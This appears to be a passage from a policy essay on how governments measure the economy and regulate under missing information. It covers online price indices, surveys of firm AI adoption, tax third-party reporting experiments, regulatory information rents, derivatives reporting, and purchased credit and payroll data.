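The false price index distorted other official figures. Repricing that basket raised the estimated share of Argentines in extreme poverty in early 2011 from 2.5 to 6.69 per cent, and the share in poverty from 9.9 to 25.9 per cent. Cavallo calculated that economic growth in the year to March 2011 would have been about 0.5 per cent instead of the reported 10 per cent if the prices in the national accounts had risen as fast as the online index since 2007.

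The method worked even though a single supermarket is a highly unrepresentative sample. In Meng's terms, the correlation between a product's being in the data and its price rise was probably small, because competing shops face similar costs and tend to raise prices by similar amounts over a year, even if not in the same week. Any remaining selection bias was trivial next to a gap of 12 percentage points. In the vaccination surveys, by contrast, the people who answered differed from those who did not in how likely they were to be vaccinated.

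Cavallo could also publish the online index every day and collect its prices from abroad, which mattered from 2011, when the Argentine government began fining economists who produced their own estimates. The manipulation continued until a new government took office in December 2015, according to Cavallo and Rigobon's *The Billion Prices Project* (2016). By 2010 their project, based at MIT, was collecting 5 million prices a day from more than 300 retailers in 50 countries, and they later formed a company that sells daily inflation figures to central banks and investors. They found that in many countries online prices change direction before the official index does.

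But official statistics were still needed. Shop websites show what things cost but not how much people buy, so Cavallo needed spending weights from official household surveys. His evidence against INDEC also depended on trustworthy official figures from Chile, Colombia and the others, which he used to show that his method worked. Cavallo and Rigobon add that the web has few prices for services, which are a large part of household spending. Private series can also end, as when Cavallo's website, Inflación Verdadera, stopped publishing an Argentine index in February 2018.

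### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau asks American firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses in panels of roughly 200,000. In February 2026, 18 per cent of firms reported using AI in some part of their business. In the same month, 48 per cent of the businesses in an index by Ramp, an expense-management company, were paying for an AI product. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 review for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, Goldschlag compares these figures with others and finds that estimates for 2025 alone range from 9 to 78 per cent.

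Selection accounts for some of the difference. Ramp's clients chose a young technology company to handle their spending, so they are probably keener on new software than the average restaurant or plumber. Goldschlag concludes that one cannot infer national rates from the index without proper reweighting.

Much of the remaining gap between the estimates comes from how they define AI use. Ramp counts paid subscriptions, so it includes firms whose staff never open the product and misses those whose staff use only free chatbots. The 78 per cent comes from a survey that asked executives about the use of any of several technologies, including robots and self-driving vehicles. In the same survey, 54 per cent reported using AI to generate text. The Census Bureau's figure rose from 10 to 17 per cent in November 2025 because the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than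 only "in the production of goods and services".

A percentage of firms also counts a corner shop and a carmaker equally. Brookings' *Counting AI* (2026), by the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, cites a Census survey in which fewer than 6 per cent of firms regularly used AI in 2018. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure to 18 per cent, because large firms had adopted AI sooner. Both figures are correct, but politicians worried about small businesses need the first and those worried about workers need the second, which still does not show how many employees used AI themselves.

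Only about 10 to 15 per cent of the firms approached for the Census Bureau's survey respond. If firms that use AI were twice as likely to respond as firms that do not, a published AI use rate of 18 per cent would mean a true rate of about 10 per cent. Nothing suggests a bias that large, but the low response rate makes one possible. The bureau draws its sample from a list of the country's employers, so it knows which firms have not answered and can compare their size and industry with those of the firms that have. Ramp cannot make the same comparison because it has no list of the businesses that never became its clients.

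The survey also lacks detail. According to Goldschlag, the bureau has to suppress about 28 per cent of its state-level figures to protect firms' confidentiality. Makridis and Brynjolfsson note that the survey cannot measure how heavily a firm uses AI, what share of its workers or tasks this affects, or what people do with AI at home. The bureau's larger Annual Business Survey has more questions, but it does not include those on AI every year, and the answers are about two years old when published.

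AI companies can supply much of that missing detail. For example, Goldschlag notes that Anthropic's first Economic Index found that software development and writing made up about half of Claude's use, and that 36 per cent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. The second figure is easy to misread because Anthropic matches conversations to occupations by the type of task, so a landlord who asks Claude about a lease adds to the apparent use of AI in legal work. The index measures which kinds of work people bring to Claude, and finding out how many lawyers use it would require a survey of lawyers.

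### Why chatbot tasks do not show lost jobs

Politicians mainly want to know whether AI is putting people out of work, and usage data are a poor guide to that. If a firm's ten bookkeepers spend 30 per cent of their time on invoices and a chatbot halves that time, it frees 15 per cent of their hours, the equivalent of one and a half jobs. The firm might dismiss somebody, take on more clients with the same staff, let people go home earlier, or have them check accounts that nobody had time to check before. The messages to the chatbot could be identical in each case.

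Some of the people affected by AI never appear in an AI company's data. A translator may lose a client who starts using a chatbot instead. The AI company receives the client's request but cannot tell whether the client would otherwise have paid a translator, asked a bilingual colleague or left the document unread. A worker who loses a job may also stop using the employer's account, so the people hurt most can disappear from the records.

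Surveys instead ask employers about the effects of AI. More than 95 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. Among firms that used AI, 44 per cent said it helped workers with their tasks, 10 per cent had used it to replace tasks, and 11 per cent had created new ones. These answers do not fit well with the idea that heavy chatbot use for a task means the people who do it are losing their jobs. But they are managers' opinions, and Goldschlag expects such opinions to become less reliable over time, because a firm that has reorganised around AI can no longer tell whether a change in staffing came from AI or from the reorganisation.

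Payroll data record jobs, so they can be compared with official employment statistics more directly than data on tasks can. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used ADP's records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations that AI could affect most. These workers' employment fell by 16 per cent relative to that of less exposed workers, even after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. The official household survey could not have shown this, because it reaches too few young programmers in a month to support conclusions about them. ADP's data are more detailed here, and possibly available sooner.

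Company data do not establish why employment fell in jobs exposed to AI. Goldschlag describes studies of online job advertisements and career profiles that found the decline had begun before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Another study found that policies on working from home predicted the fall in junior hiring better than AI did. Even perfect payroll records would not resolve the question, because they show who lost a job but not what would have happened without AI. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know which employers adopted AI and when, and how employment changed at otherwise similar firms that did not.

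Official statistics also have gaps. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026), a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, reviews the main federal sources and concludes that researchers cannot yet use them to establish whether AI is changing employment. Quarterly wage records can trace a worker from one employer to the next, but they arrive four to six months late and do not give the person's occupation. The monthly survey of job openings covers about 16,000 workplaces and does not ask about occupations. Weekly claims for unemployment benefit are available quickly, but in some years most unemployed people have not applied. Large employers must notify state and local governments of mass layoffs, but those governments do not have to pass the notices on to the federal government.

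Private data on job openings can include advertisements for positions the employer never meant to fill. By one estimate that Beech cites, these made up between 18 and 22 per cent of online job advertisements in 2024. Companies that sell such data usually keep their cleaning methods secret, so a buyer cannot find out how many of these advertisements they removed.

### Combining the two

Several proposals in 2026 would combine surveys, which lack detail, with usage data, which cover only a company's own users. Makridis and Brynjolfsson want the government to build a "Generative AI Intensity Index", an idea they credit to the policy group SeedAI. AI companies already count the tokens, or fragments of text, that their models process for each customer, because they charge by the token. Under the proposal, each company would convert its counts to a common unit, group them by the customer's industry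 and region, and share only the totals. NIST would set the standards. Statisticians would revise the estimate as new data came in, quarterly from surveys and far more often from token counts, much as the Atlanta Federal Reserve does when it forecasts economic growth. Beech's brief is the first of three, and leaves its recommendations to the other two.

An index of AI use based on token counts would be quick to produce, and the firms that use AI would have no forms to fill in. It would measure how much computing people buy more directly than how much it matters to them. A programming agent can use millions of tokens in an afternoon, while a manager who asks whether the night shift is still necessary uses a few hundred. If a new model gave longer answers to the same questions, the index would rise although nobody was using AI for anything new. The index's common unit is meant to make different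 companies' models comparable, but no unit of tokens can measure how AI affects workers.

Goldschlag's main proposal is for AI companies to give the statistical agencies lists of the businesses that buy their services. Agency staff would match the names to the government's own records, as they already do with firms that hold patents, and would publish only totals. Goldschlag also wants AI companies to agree, with help from official statisticians, on one method for classifying conversations by task, so that differences between companies' figures reflect differences between their users.

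Totals, which Brookings' version would use, cannot show how far the companies' customers overlap or let officials compare AI customers with firms that buy no AI. Goldschlag also doubts that AI companies could sort their customers by industry themselves, because official industry codes belong to individual workplaces and a customer account may cover a whole corporation. With names, statisticians could remove the duplicates, attach the right codes, and see whether hiring at AI customers changed relative to similar firms. But sharing names would require more trust from firms, which would have to rely on statistical confidentiality to keep the list of AI customers away from tax inspectors and regulators.

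Goldschlag also wants to improve the government's own data. He would have the Census Bureau ask about AI in every annual survey and add AI questions to the household survey. Like Palagashvili, he wants wage records to include occupations, which Washington state already requires employers to report. Occupations could also come from the line on tax returns where people write what they do. He argues that with these improved wage records, the government would not need to buy timely data from payroll companies such as ADP. But the published tables would still appear about three quarters after the event, so payroll companies would still be faster in a sudden downturn.

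In each of these schemes, statisticians could use an official benchmark to measure the selection bias and correct for it. Since June 2021, for example, one American polling panel has weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that the share of vaccinated respondents matches the CDC's count.

A single benchmark is not enough, because the bias can change. In February 2026 Ramp's figure was 48 per cent and the Census Bureau's was 18. Suppose Ramp's later rose to 56 per cent and nobody had run a new survey. The national share would be 21 per cent if it stayed at the same fraction of Ramp's figure, or 26 per cent if it stayed 30 points below. Both corrections are reasonable, but the first implies growth of 3 points and the second 8. A random sample of 1,000 firms would estimate a share of that size to within about two and a half points, which is just enough to tell 21 from 26 per cent, provided most of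 the chosen firms answered.

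## What a tax office or regulator loses when it cannot see

The cost of missing information is easier to measure in taxation, because an auditor can work out what somebody owed and compare it with what they paid. Nobody can put a price on misjudging the share of firms that use AI by a few percentage points. Supporters of restraint would accept the cost of missing information in return for a government that knows less, so their argument depends on that cost being small.

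### Income that somebody else reports

Danish employers and banks report most people's income to the tax office. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), using a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax office thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The audits found that people had failed to declare about 0.3 per cent of the income that a third party also reported, and about 37 per cent of the income that no third party reported.

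Self-reported income was only about 5 per cent of the total but accounted for 87 per cent of the evasion that auditors detected, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary by the NBER, an American economic research organisation. Out of every 1,000 kroner of income, people hid 18 or 19 of the roughly 50 that were self-reported and about 3 of the other 950. Denmark's low overall evasion, around 2 per cent of income, therefore depended on third parties reporting almost all income.

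Economists often model evasion as a gamble. Someone who hides income keeps the tax with probability 1 − *p*. With probability *p* the tax office catches them, and they pay the tax plus a fine of θ times the tax. They gain on average if 1 − *p* is greater than θ*p*, which means that *p* must be below 1/(1 + θ). If the fine equals the tax, θ is 1, so they gain on average whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Tax offices audit far fewer than half of returns, so the model implies that nearly everybody should cheat. For wages that an employer has reported, though, *p* is close to 1 even without an audit, because a computer can compare the employer's figure with the worker's.

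The Danish tax office tested this the following year by sending some people in each group a letter that put their chance of an audit at 50 or 100 per cent. The letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither changed what people declared of the income that third parties reported, where they had almost nothing left to correct.

Business owners may differ from employees in ways unrelated to reporting, so the gap between 0.3 and 37 per cent may not be due only to information. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, got closer to the effect of information by comparing different sales by the same firm. She worked with the tax authority in Chile, where firms pay a 19 per cent value added tax (VAT) on the difference between their sales and their purchases. A baker who buys flour for 100 pesos can take 19 pesos off the bakery's tax bill by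 keeping the miller's receipt. The baker therefore insists on a receipt, and the miller's sale is also recorded in the bakery's books. People who buy bread to eat have no VAT to reduce and rarely want a receipt, so the buyer usually has no record of the sale.

The tax authority sent letters threatening closer scrutiny to about 102,000 firms, chosen at random from some 446,000. The median firm's declared VAT rose by about 12 per cent, then returned to normal over about fifteen months. The increase was much smaller for sales to other firms than for sales to consumers, even within the same business. Pomeranz argues that firms were already hiding less of what they sold to one another, because an auditor can more easily prove a hidden sale when the buyer has a receipt, so the letters had less evasion to correct.

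In a second experiment the authority picked 5,600 firms, mostly tiny and rural, whose declared costs looked suspiciously high, and told a random half that an audit was coming. VAT payments rose among the warned firms' suppliers but not among their customers. An auditor would find the suppliers' sales in the warned firms' purchase books. Because of delays and a large earthquake, the authority audited only about 27 per cent of the firms, so the result is based on 2,829 trading partners.

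Most of these records were handwritten books in the firms' own offices. The tax authority could read them only during an audit, yet they still deterred evasion. That supports the view that it matters little who keeps the records as long as the law gives officials access. But the paper trail had done little to deter the suspect firms before the warning arrived, and Pomeranz concludes that information works only when combined with a credible threat to use it.

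Officials can also know too little for a threat to work. A Cato Institute research brief describes how Ecuador's tax authority told almost 8,000 firms that their declared revenue did not match what others had reported. The firms raised their declared revenue but also raised their declared costs by almost as much. The authority collected only slightly more tax because it had outside evidence about the firms' revenue but very little about their costs.

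### What Americans fail to declare

The IRS, the US federal tax office, estimates that people misreport about 1 per cent of income when a third party reports it and withholds the tax, as employers do with wages. The figure is 6 per cent when a third party reports the income but doesn't withhold tax, and 55 per cent when there is little or no third-party reporting, as with a plumber's takings.

For 2022 the IRS (2024) projected that Americans and their businesses would fail to pay $696 billion on time, about 15 per cent of what they owed. People who understated their income accounted for $381 billion of this, and $179 billion of that came from income with little or no third-party reporting, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. If third parties reported that income and misreporting fell from 55 to 6 per cent, the $179 billion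 would shrink to about $20 billion. The gain of nearly $160 billion a year is an upper limit, since nobody can report every cash payment and some people would do what Ecuador's firms did.

The 55 per cent figure is also uncertain, because the IRS's estimates are weakest for the income it finds hardest to see. The IRS audits randomly chosen returns, then adjusts for what auditors miss by estimating what the best examiner would have found. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that this adjustment raised estimated underreporting by individuals in 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and from $34 billion to $80 billion for people who run unincorporated businesses alone. The IRS audited about 45,000 returns for this research in 2001 but now plans on 4,000 a year.

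The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) assumes that people were as honest in 2022 as audits found them to be in 2014–2016. If evasion had doubled since then, the projections would not show it. Barry Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update due in autumn 2025 was still missing after April 2026, when the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told senators that it was reviewing how much of the gap was "addressable". Johnson, who ran the agency's research programme, supports the review but argues that without the regular estimates nobody will be able to tell what effect recent changes to tax law and staffing have had.

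The revenue a government loses when it cannot see income also depends on its tax rate. If people hide a third of their business income, a 45 per cent tax loses three times as much as a tax of 15 per cent, the standard rate in Hong Kong under John Cowperthwaite. This is one reason many governments with higher taxes have extended third-party reporting to people who earn money through online platforms.

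### The price of not knowing a firm's costs

A regulator that sets prices or standards for a company needs to know what the company can afford, but the company usually knows more about that than the regulator does. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, attribute this to the company's greater resources, its day-to-day management of production and its frequent contact with customers.

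Suppose a regulator wants to buy a service worth 40 to the public. Only one firm can provide it, and its cost is equally likely to be 10 or 20. The firm knows its cost and will refuse any payment below it. The table shows what the public gains after paying the firm.

| The regulator | If the cost is 10 | If the cost is 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the cost and pays exactly that | 30 | 20 | 25 |
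| Does not know, and offers 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Does not know, and offers 10 | 30 | 0 (the firm refuses) | 15 |

A regulator that does not know the firm's cost does best by offering 20. Half the time the cost is only 10, and the firm keeps the other 10 because nobody can prove that it could have done the work for less. On average, the public gains 5 less than it would if the regulator knew the cost, and this 5 is the firm's information rent.

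In this example the rent goes to the firm's shareholders, so society has not lost it. But if the government pays the firm from taxes, raising the money does cause a loss, because taxes discourage work and lead people to spend effort avoiding them. Armstrong and Sappington quote the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont's suggestion that each dollar of tax costs about 30 cents extra in rich countries and over a dollar extra in poorer ones. At 30 cents, paying a rent of 5 wastes another 1.5.

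A regulator that does not know a firm's costs can also miss out on useful services. Suppose a service is worth 25 to the public and is equally likely to cost the firm 10 or 20. A regulator that knows the cost can pay exactly that, so the public gains 15 or 5, an average of 10. A regulator that does not know can offer 20, which the firm always accepts, for a gain of 5, or offer 10, for an average gain of 7.5. Offering 10 is better for the public on average, but half the time the firm refuses and people go without a service worth more than it costs, which benefits neither the public nor the firm.

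Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982) derives the best policy for a regulator that does not know a firm's costs. The regulator asks the firm to report its costs, then sets the price and any subsidy based on the report. The policy must keep the firm from losing money and give it no reason to lie. Because a low-cost firm can claim high costs, the regulator must either let it earn as much by telling the truth as it would by lying or make the high-cost contract less attractive, for example by buying less under it. The regulator can therefore reduce the low-cost firm's extra profit only by accepting less service from a high-cost firm.

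Seeing the firm's accounts does not fully solve this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), which explains the work for which the French economist won a Nobel prize, describes a model by Laffont and Tirole in which the regulator can see what the firm spent but not how hard it tried to spend less. A regulator who refunds all costs gives the firm no reason to keep them low. For some decisions, then, the regulator needs to know what a company could have done, which records of what it did don't show.

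An AI company that tells officials how much a safeguard would cost, or how many ordinary users it would annoy, is in the same position as the firm that claims a cost of 20. If officials cannot check these claims, they will either accept a weaker rule than the company could have met or risk imposing one that does more harm than good.

### What regulators could not see in 2008

Financial regulators before 2008 could examine individual banks but could not see the full network of promises between banks. Many of these promises were derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays. A credit default swap, for example, works like insurance, because the seller pays the buyer if a named borrower defaults. Banks negotiated most of these contracts privately, and each party knew only its own.

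Suppose three banks each insure $10 billion of loans with the same company. Each bank's supervisor sees only a sensibly insured bank, but the insurer will owe $30 billion if the borrowers all default together. AIG had sold this kind of protection on a much larger scale, and after it nearly collapsed in September 2008, the US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it.

Not knowing could also make losses look larger than they were. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that month, people feared that sellers of insurance on its debt would have to pay as much as $400 billion. Many firms had both bought and sold the insurance, so most of what they owed cancelled out, and only about $5 billion changed hands. Until the payments were settled, lenders who could not tell which firms were exposed had reason to avoid them all.

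In 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed that firms should report every privately negotiated derivative to a central database. The United States wrote this into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the European Union followed in 2012. The early reports were hard to use because firms had filled in the same fields in different ways. In 2013 Scott O'Malia, a member of the commission that oversees most American derivatives, said that its staff could not find the "London Whale" trades in the new files, although those trades had lost JPMorgan more than $6 billion the year before. Regulators have since agreed on standard formats and on a 20-character code for every company that trades, so they can add up one company's contracts across several banks.

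Regulators can miss risks in contracts that firms do not have to report. In March 2021 Archegos, a private investment firm, collapsed after using derivatives to bet on a handful of shares through several banks at once, and the banks lost about $10 billion in total. Each bank knew about its own contracts with Archegos, but the American rule requiring such contracts to be reported to a database did not take effect until that November.

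Dodd-Frank also set up a council of the top regulators and an Office of Financial Research (OFR) in the Treasury to supply it with data and analysis (Kutler, 2026, *U.S. Treasury’s Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*). Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains that senior policymakers had discovered during the crisis that they lacked data, particularly on finance outside the closely regulated banks. In 2024 the office ordered firms to report part of the market for short-term loans against bonds, which regulators had never been able to see in full.

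The Office of Financial Research is now much smaller. According to *Saved by the Byrd?*, a Risk.net article, the budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have ended its funding. The final law spared it, but the Treasury cut it anyway. CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) reports that the office lost half its workforce in 2025 and faced a further cut of 30 per cent. The Treasury's budget summary, *Office of Financial Research*, gives 189 full-time staff for 2025 and 72 for 2026 and 2027, with spending falling from $100.5 million to $62.0 million over the same period. Government Executive (2026) points out that the cuts don't reduce the deficit, because fees on large financial firms pay for the office. Greg Feldberg, in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, argues that the country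 needs such an office most when financial innovation is speeding up.

The effect of the reporting rules is hard to judge. No crisis on the scale of 2008 has followed, but banks also hold more capital than they did then, and regulators cannot count the failures that the data helped them prevent.

### Four jobs for a regulator of AI

What a regulator needs from an AI company depends on the job in hand.

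Outsiders' information is weakest for noticing harm, because serious harms are often rare. Suppose that after an update the share of users whom a chatbot encourages to stop taking prescribed medicine rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 a week. In a country with 50 million users, that means 10,000 people a week instead of 5,000. A survey of 60,000 users, about as many as the households that the US unemployment survey approaches each month, would find on average 6 such people before the update and 12 after, if they all recognised what had happened and admitted it. Chance alone can easily change counts that small by several people. Hospitals would treat some of those who fell ill but would not know to ask about a chatbot. The company could search its own conversations, as OpenAI did to estimate how many users showed signs of suicidal planning.

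Officials who set a threshold need to know what would change if it were stricter or looser. A rule might require chatbots to apply teenage protections to anyone the company's software judges likely to be under 18. Suppose 4 million of a chatbot's 50 million users are minors. At a strict cut-off, the software catches 70 per cent of the minors and wrongly restricts 2 per cent of the adults, or 920,000 people. At a looser one, it catches 90 per cent of the minors and restricts 10 per cent of the adults, or 4.6 million people. The looser setting protects 800,000 more minors and inconveniences nearly 3.7 million more adults. Officials can debate whether that is worthwhile only if they know the error rates, which only the company can measure. A company that dislikes the rule has a reason to exaggerate how many adults it would affect.

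Proving a case requires less data, but about more specific events. If a consumer agency suspects that a chatbot steers people towards its owner's paid products, officials can pose as customers and record the answers to establish what the chatbot does. To show how many customers it misled, over what period and whether managers knew, the agency needs the company's logs and internal messages. It can demand these once it has grounds for suspicion, if the company has kept them, and it does not need a monthly feed of everybody's conversations in the meantime.

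To judge whether a rule worked, a regulator has to compare the people it affected with similar people it did not. Suppose a government makes chatbots suggest a break after an hour, and heavy users' time in conversation falls by 8 per cent. If it also fell by 6 per cent among similar users who never saw the message, the rule accounts for only about 2 percentage points. The Danish and Chilean tax offices could make such comparisons because they chose at random who received a letter and already held everyone's returns. A regulator could ask AI companies to introduce a new safeguard for a random half of their users first. It would also need figures from before the rule. It could not tell from one company's logs whether people who took a break had opened a rival's chatbot instead.

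### When regulators have the data and do nothing

Officials who know more often don't do more, though much of the argument so far assumes they will. American law requires drug manufacturers and distributors to report their shipments of opioid painkillers to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Between 2006 and 2012 the reports covered about 76 billion pills of oxycodone and hydrocodone, and some small towns received many times what their residents could plausibly have needed. The agency brought some cases, but the shipments and opioid deaths continued.

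Sole proprietors are among the largest sources of unpaid US tax. GAO found that the IRS's plan for spending tens of billions of dollars in new funding did not address them, and that the agency had not acted on earlier advice to connect its research audits to its enforcement. The Treasury's 2027 budget also cuts data analysis more than collection at the Office of Financial Research, taking 36 per cent from research and analysis and 12 per cent from the data centre.

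The objection has less force for taxes. Denmark's tax office did not have to decide to act on each wage report, because taxpayers knew that its computers would detect any discrepancy and so declared the right amount. A regulator's data seldom have this automatic effect. Somebody has to read them, see a pattern, and be willing to confront a company that has good lawyers. A government that collected usage data without hiring such people would burden companies and users with reporting for little benefit.

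Still, the opioid reports became useful when others could read them. A court gave them to the local governments suing the industry, and newspapers won their public release in 2019. Three distributors and Johnson & Johnson later agreed to pay up to $26 billion to settle the claims. If the law had never required the reports, the local governments would have found it much harder to show how many pills each company had sent where.

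### Whether lawsuits or audits could do instead

Some critics of reporting requirements would rather make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Officials would then not need to know what a safeguard costs. Suppose a safeguard costs some companies 10 and others 20, and that users suffer harm worth 15 at each company without it. A company that must pay for the harm will install the safeguard if it costs 10 and pay the 15 if it costs 20, which keeps the total cost as low as possible in both cases. A regulator who doesn't know each company's costs would waste 5 at every company where the safeguard costs 20 by requiring it everywhere, or lose 5 at every company where it costs 10 by not requiring it at all.

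But the result depends on victims bringing claims. If only one in three does, the company expects to pay 5 and will not install the safeguard even when it costs 10. Courts could triple the damages to make up for the missing claims, but they would first have to know that two-thirds of victims across the population had not brought claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI after finding his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Many people who might have a claim will never find such evidence. For instance, a jobseeker whom an employer's AI system wrongly rejected usually receives the same email as every other rejected applicant.

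Audits can make up for much of the information a regulator lacks, if it knows whom to audit and what to look for. In the earlier example, a firm's cost is either 10 or 20. The regulator offers to pay whatever cost the firm reports, audits one in four of the firms that report 20, and makes any liar repay the extra 10 and pay a fine of 30. A low-cost firm that lies has a three-in-four chance of gaining 10 and a one-in-four chance of losing 30, so on average it gains nothing. Half of all firms have a cost of 20, so the regulator audits one contract in eight. If an audit costs 8, auditing costs an average of 1 per contract, and the public gains 24 instead of 20. If liars only had to repay the extra 10, the regulator would have to audit every firm that reported a cost of 20.

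Rare harms are much harder to audit. An auditor who read a week's conversations from 10,000 randomly chosen users would expect to find one or two people whom the chatbot had told to stop taking their medicine, too few to tell whether the problem was growing. To find enough cases, the auditor would need software to search all the conversations, the same data a reporting requirement would have used.

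Audits also achieve more where other records exist. When Chile's tax authority warned small rural firms of audits, their suppliers paid more tax, because an auditor could trace the suppliers through the firms' books. An AI company's logs would not help an auditor check its rivals in this way. Auditing one company might frighten its rivals into behaving better, but officials would still have no record of what had happened to the rivals' users.

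## Whether governments can rely on data they buy or are given

Audits give officials occasional access to a company's records. A government that wants a steady supply but has no law requiring one must buy the records or accept them for free. American agencies have done both for years. Financial regulators buy samples of people's credit files, state benefit offices buy wage records, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, received free payroll data until the supplier stopped sending it. AI companies now offer the government usage data on similar terms, so these older arrangements are the best evidence of how long such offers last and what they cost.

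### Samples of credit files

In the nineteenth century, American shopkeepers began sharing lists of customers who did not pay, and some firms made a business of keeping the lists. Two brothers founded one of these firms, the Retail Credit Company, now Equifax, in Atlanta in 1899. By the 1960s these credit bureaus held files on a large share of American adults, and the files covered much more than debts. Retail Credit also worked for insurers, and its inspectors asked neighbours about a person's drinking, marriage and housekeeping. People had no right to see their own files, and a lender who turned them down did not have to mention the bureau.

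In 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which let credit bureaus go on collecting data but allowed them to sell reports only to lenders, insurers, employers and others with a purpose listed in the act. A lender that refuses somebody because of a report must tell them which bureau supplied it, and they can then find out what the file contains and dispute mistakes. Bureaus must drop most unpaid debts after seven years. A government agency without a listed purpose can get little more than a person's name, addresses and employers, unless a court orders the bureau to hand over the rest or one of the later exceptions for counter-terrorism applies.

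The act does not require lenders to send records to a bureau. Lenders do it because they want to know what an applicant owes elsewhere, and the bureaus can tell them only if other lenders report too. Most large lenders report to all three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, so the three hold largely the same facts.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York buys a sample of Equifax's credit files after the company removes names and other identifying details. The sample consists of everyone whose Social Security number ends in one of five chosen pairs of digits. There are 100 possible pairs, so this is 5 per cent of the people who have both a credit file and a Social Security number. The bank adds the other people at the same addresses and follows everyone quarterly, with records going back to 1999.

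The Federal Reserve's own survey of household finances reaches a few thousand families every three years. Economists who compared it with data reported by lenders found that the totals for mortgages and most other debts were close, but the credit card debt that families reported was nearly 40 per cent lower than the amount lenders reported.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lending, has a similar panel of credit files from Experian. The bureau opened in July 2011 and awarded Experian the contract fourteen months later, according to CFPB's *Consumer Credit Information Panel* (2012). CFPB's *Experian Contract CFP-13-C-00003* explains that the files come without identifying information. The panel includes about one file in 48, or some 5 million people. In a county with 100,000 borrowers, it would include about 2,000, enough to estimate the share behind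 on their loans to within about one percentage point. A national survey of a few thousand families would reach one or two people there.

The CFPB agreed in February 2026 to pay Experian $1,051,550 for a year of monthly data, according to HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts. That is about 21 cents per person per year, while the Census Bureau's American Community Survey costs about $62 per household. The comparison overstates the value of the credit data, because credit files have no information on income, education or language. Still, it shows that a company can cheaply sell a sample of records it already keeps for other customers.

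Credit bureau panels leave out adults with no credit file, who tend to be young or poor. Their figures also change when reporting rules change. During and after the pandemic, missed payments on federal student loans did not appear in credit files. When they returned in early 2025, the share of student debt that was seriously overdue rose from less than 1 per cent to almost 8 per cent in one quarter, although borrowers had been falling behind for longer. In 2023 the bureaus stopped listing medical debts in collection below $500, and unpaid debts disappeared from millions of people's files.

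The people in the files bear most of the harm from the credit-reporting system. Between January 2024 and June 2025 the CFPB received almost 4.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting, about 3.9 million of them concerning the three national bureaus, according to CFPB (2025). The bureaus blame part of the volume on credit-repair firms that file complaints in bulk, so the count overstates the number of errors. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax. The regulators' panels add little to these risks because they contain no names, but they depend on an industry that keeps files on named people.

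The companies that supply the panels have been more dependable than the CFPB, which buys them. In February 2025 new leaders at the CFPB ordered staff to stop work and began cancelling almost all of the agency's 525 contracts. Procurement staff had cancelled 79 when a lawsuit halted them, and three of these were for "consumer credit information" used by the research division, according to Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026). The agency had not reinstated any of the three by the end of January 2026. The inspector general did not name the suppliers, and the order to Experian in February 2026 shows that the main panel continued. But anyone who relies on purchased data has to consider the risk of a budget cut or a change of leadership at the buyer, as well as the seller's behaviour.

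### The Work Number

Equifax owns the Work Number, a database of people's jobs and pay that employers and payroll processors fill automatically. CFPB's *The Work Number* lists lenders, employers and government agencies among the database's users. State agencies use it to check the earnings of people who apply for food aid or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Talx created the database in 1985, and Equifax bought Talx in 2007.

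In February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders wrote to Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, about the company's prices. According to their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), about half of states use Equifax's database. In *Got Your (Work) Number*, Hartly (2025) counted 39 states that list it as a source for renewing Medicaid cover. The counts may differ because a state can list a source it rarely uses, or reach the database through a federal hub without its own contract.

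The senators took their price figures from a New York Times article of November 2025. Over four years the charge for each query rose by 126 per cent in Colorado, 120 per cent in Kansas, 95 per cent in North Carolina and 69 per cent in Connecticut. South Dakota's costs more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. Equifax raised the price of North Carolina's Medicaid contract by 24 per cent in 2022 and later by another 36 per cent. The senators date the second rise to 2025, while Common Dreams and NationofChange's *Senators probe Equifax over plans to profit from Medicaid* (2026) date it to 2024. The two rises compound to 69 per cent, so the 95 per cent must include another increase or start from a different date. The state's yearly spending on the contract rose from $11.6 million in 2022 to $22.5 million. "We have very little leverage and recourse to back out," its Medicaid director, Jay Ludlam,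 told the Times.

The senators oppose the company and rely on one newspaper, but other sources also show price increases. Fideres, a consultancy that studies competition cases, found that Colorado's prices rose by more than 170 per cent between 2016 and 2025. Private customers paid more as well. Truescreen, a background-checking firm, told its clients that the fee for an employment check would rise from $23.96 to $41.10 in January 2022.

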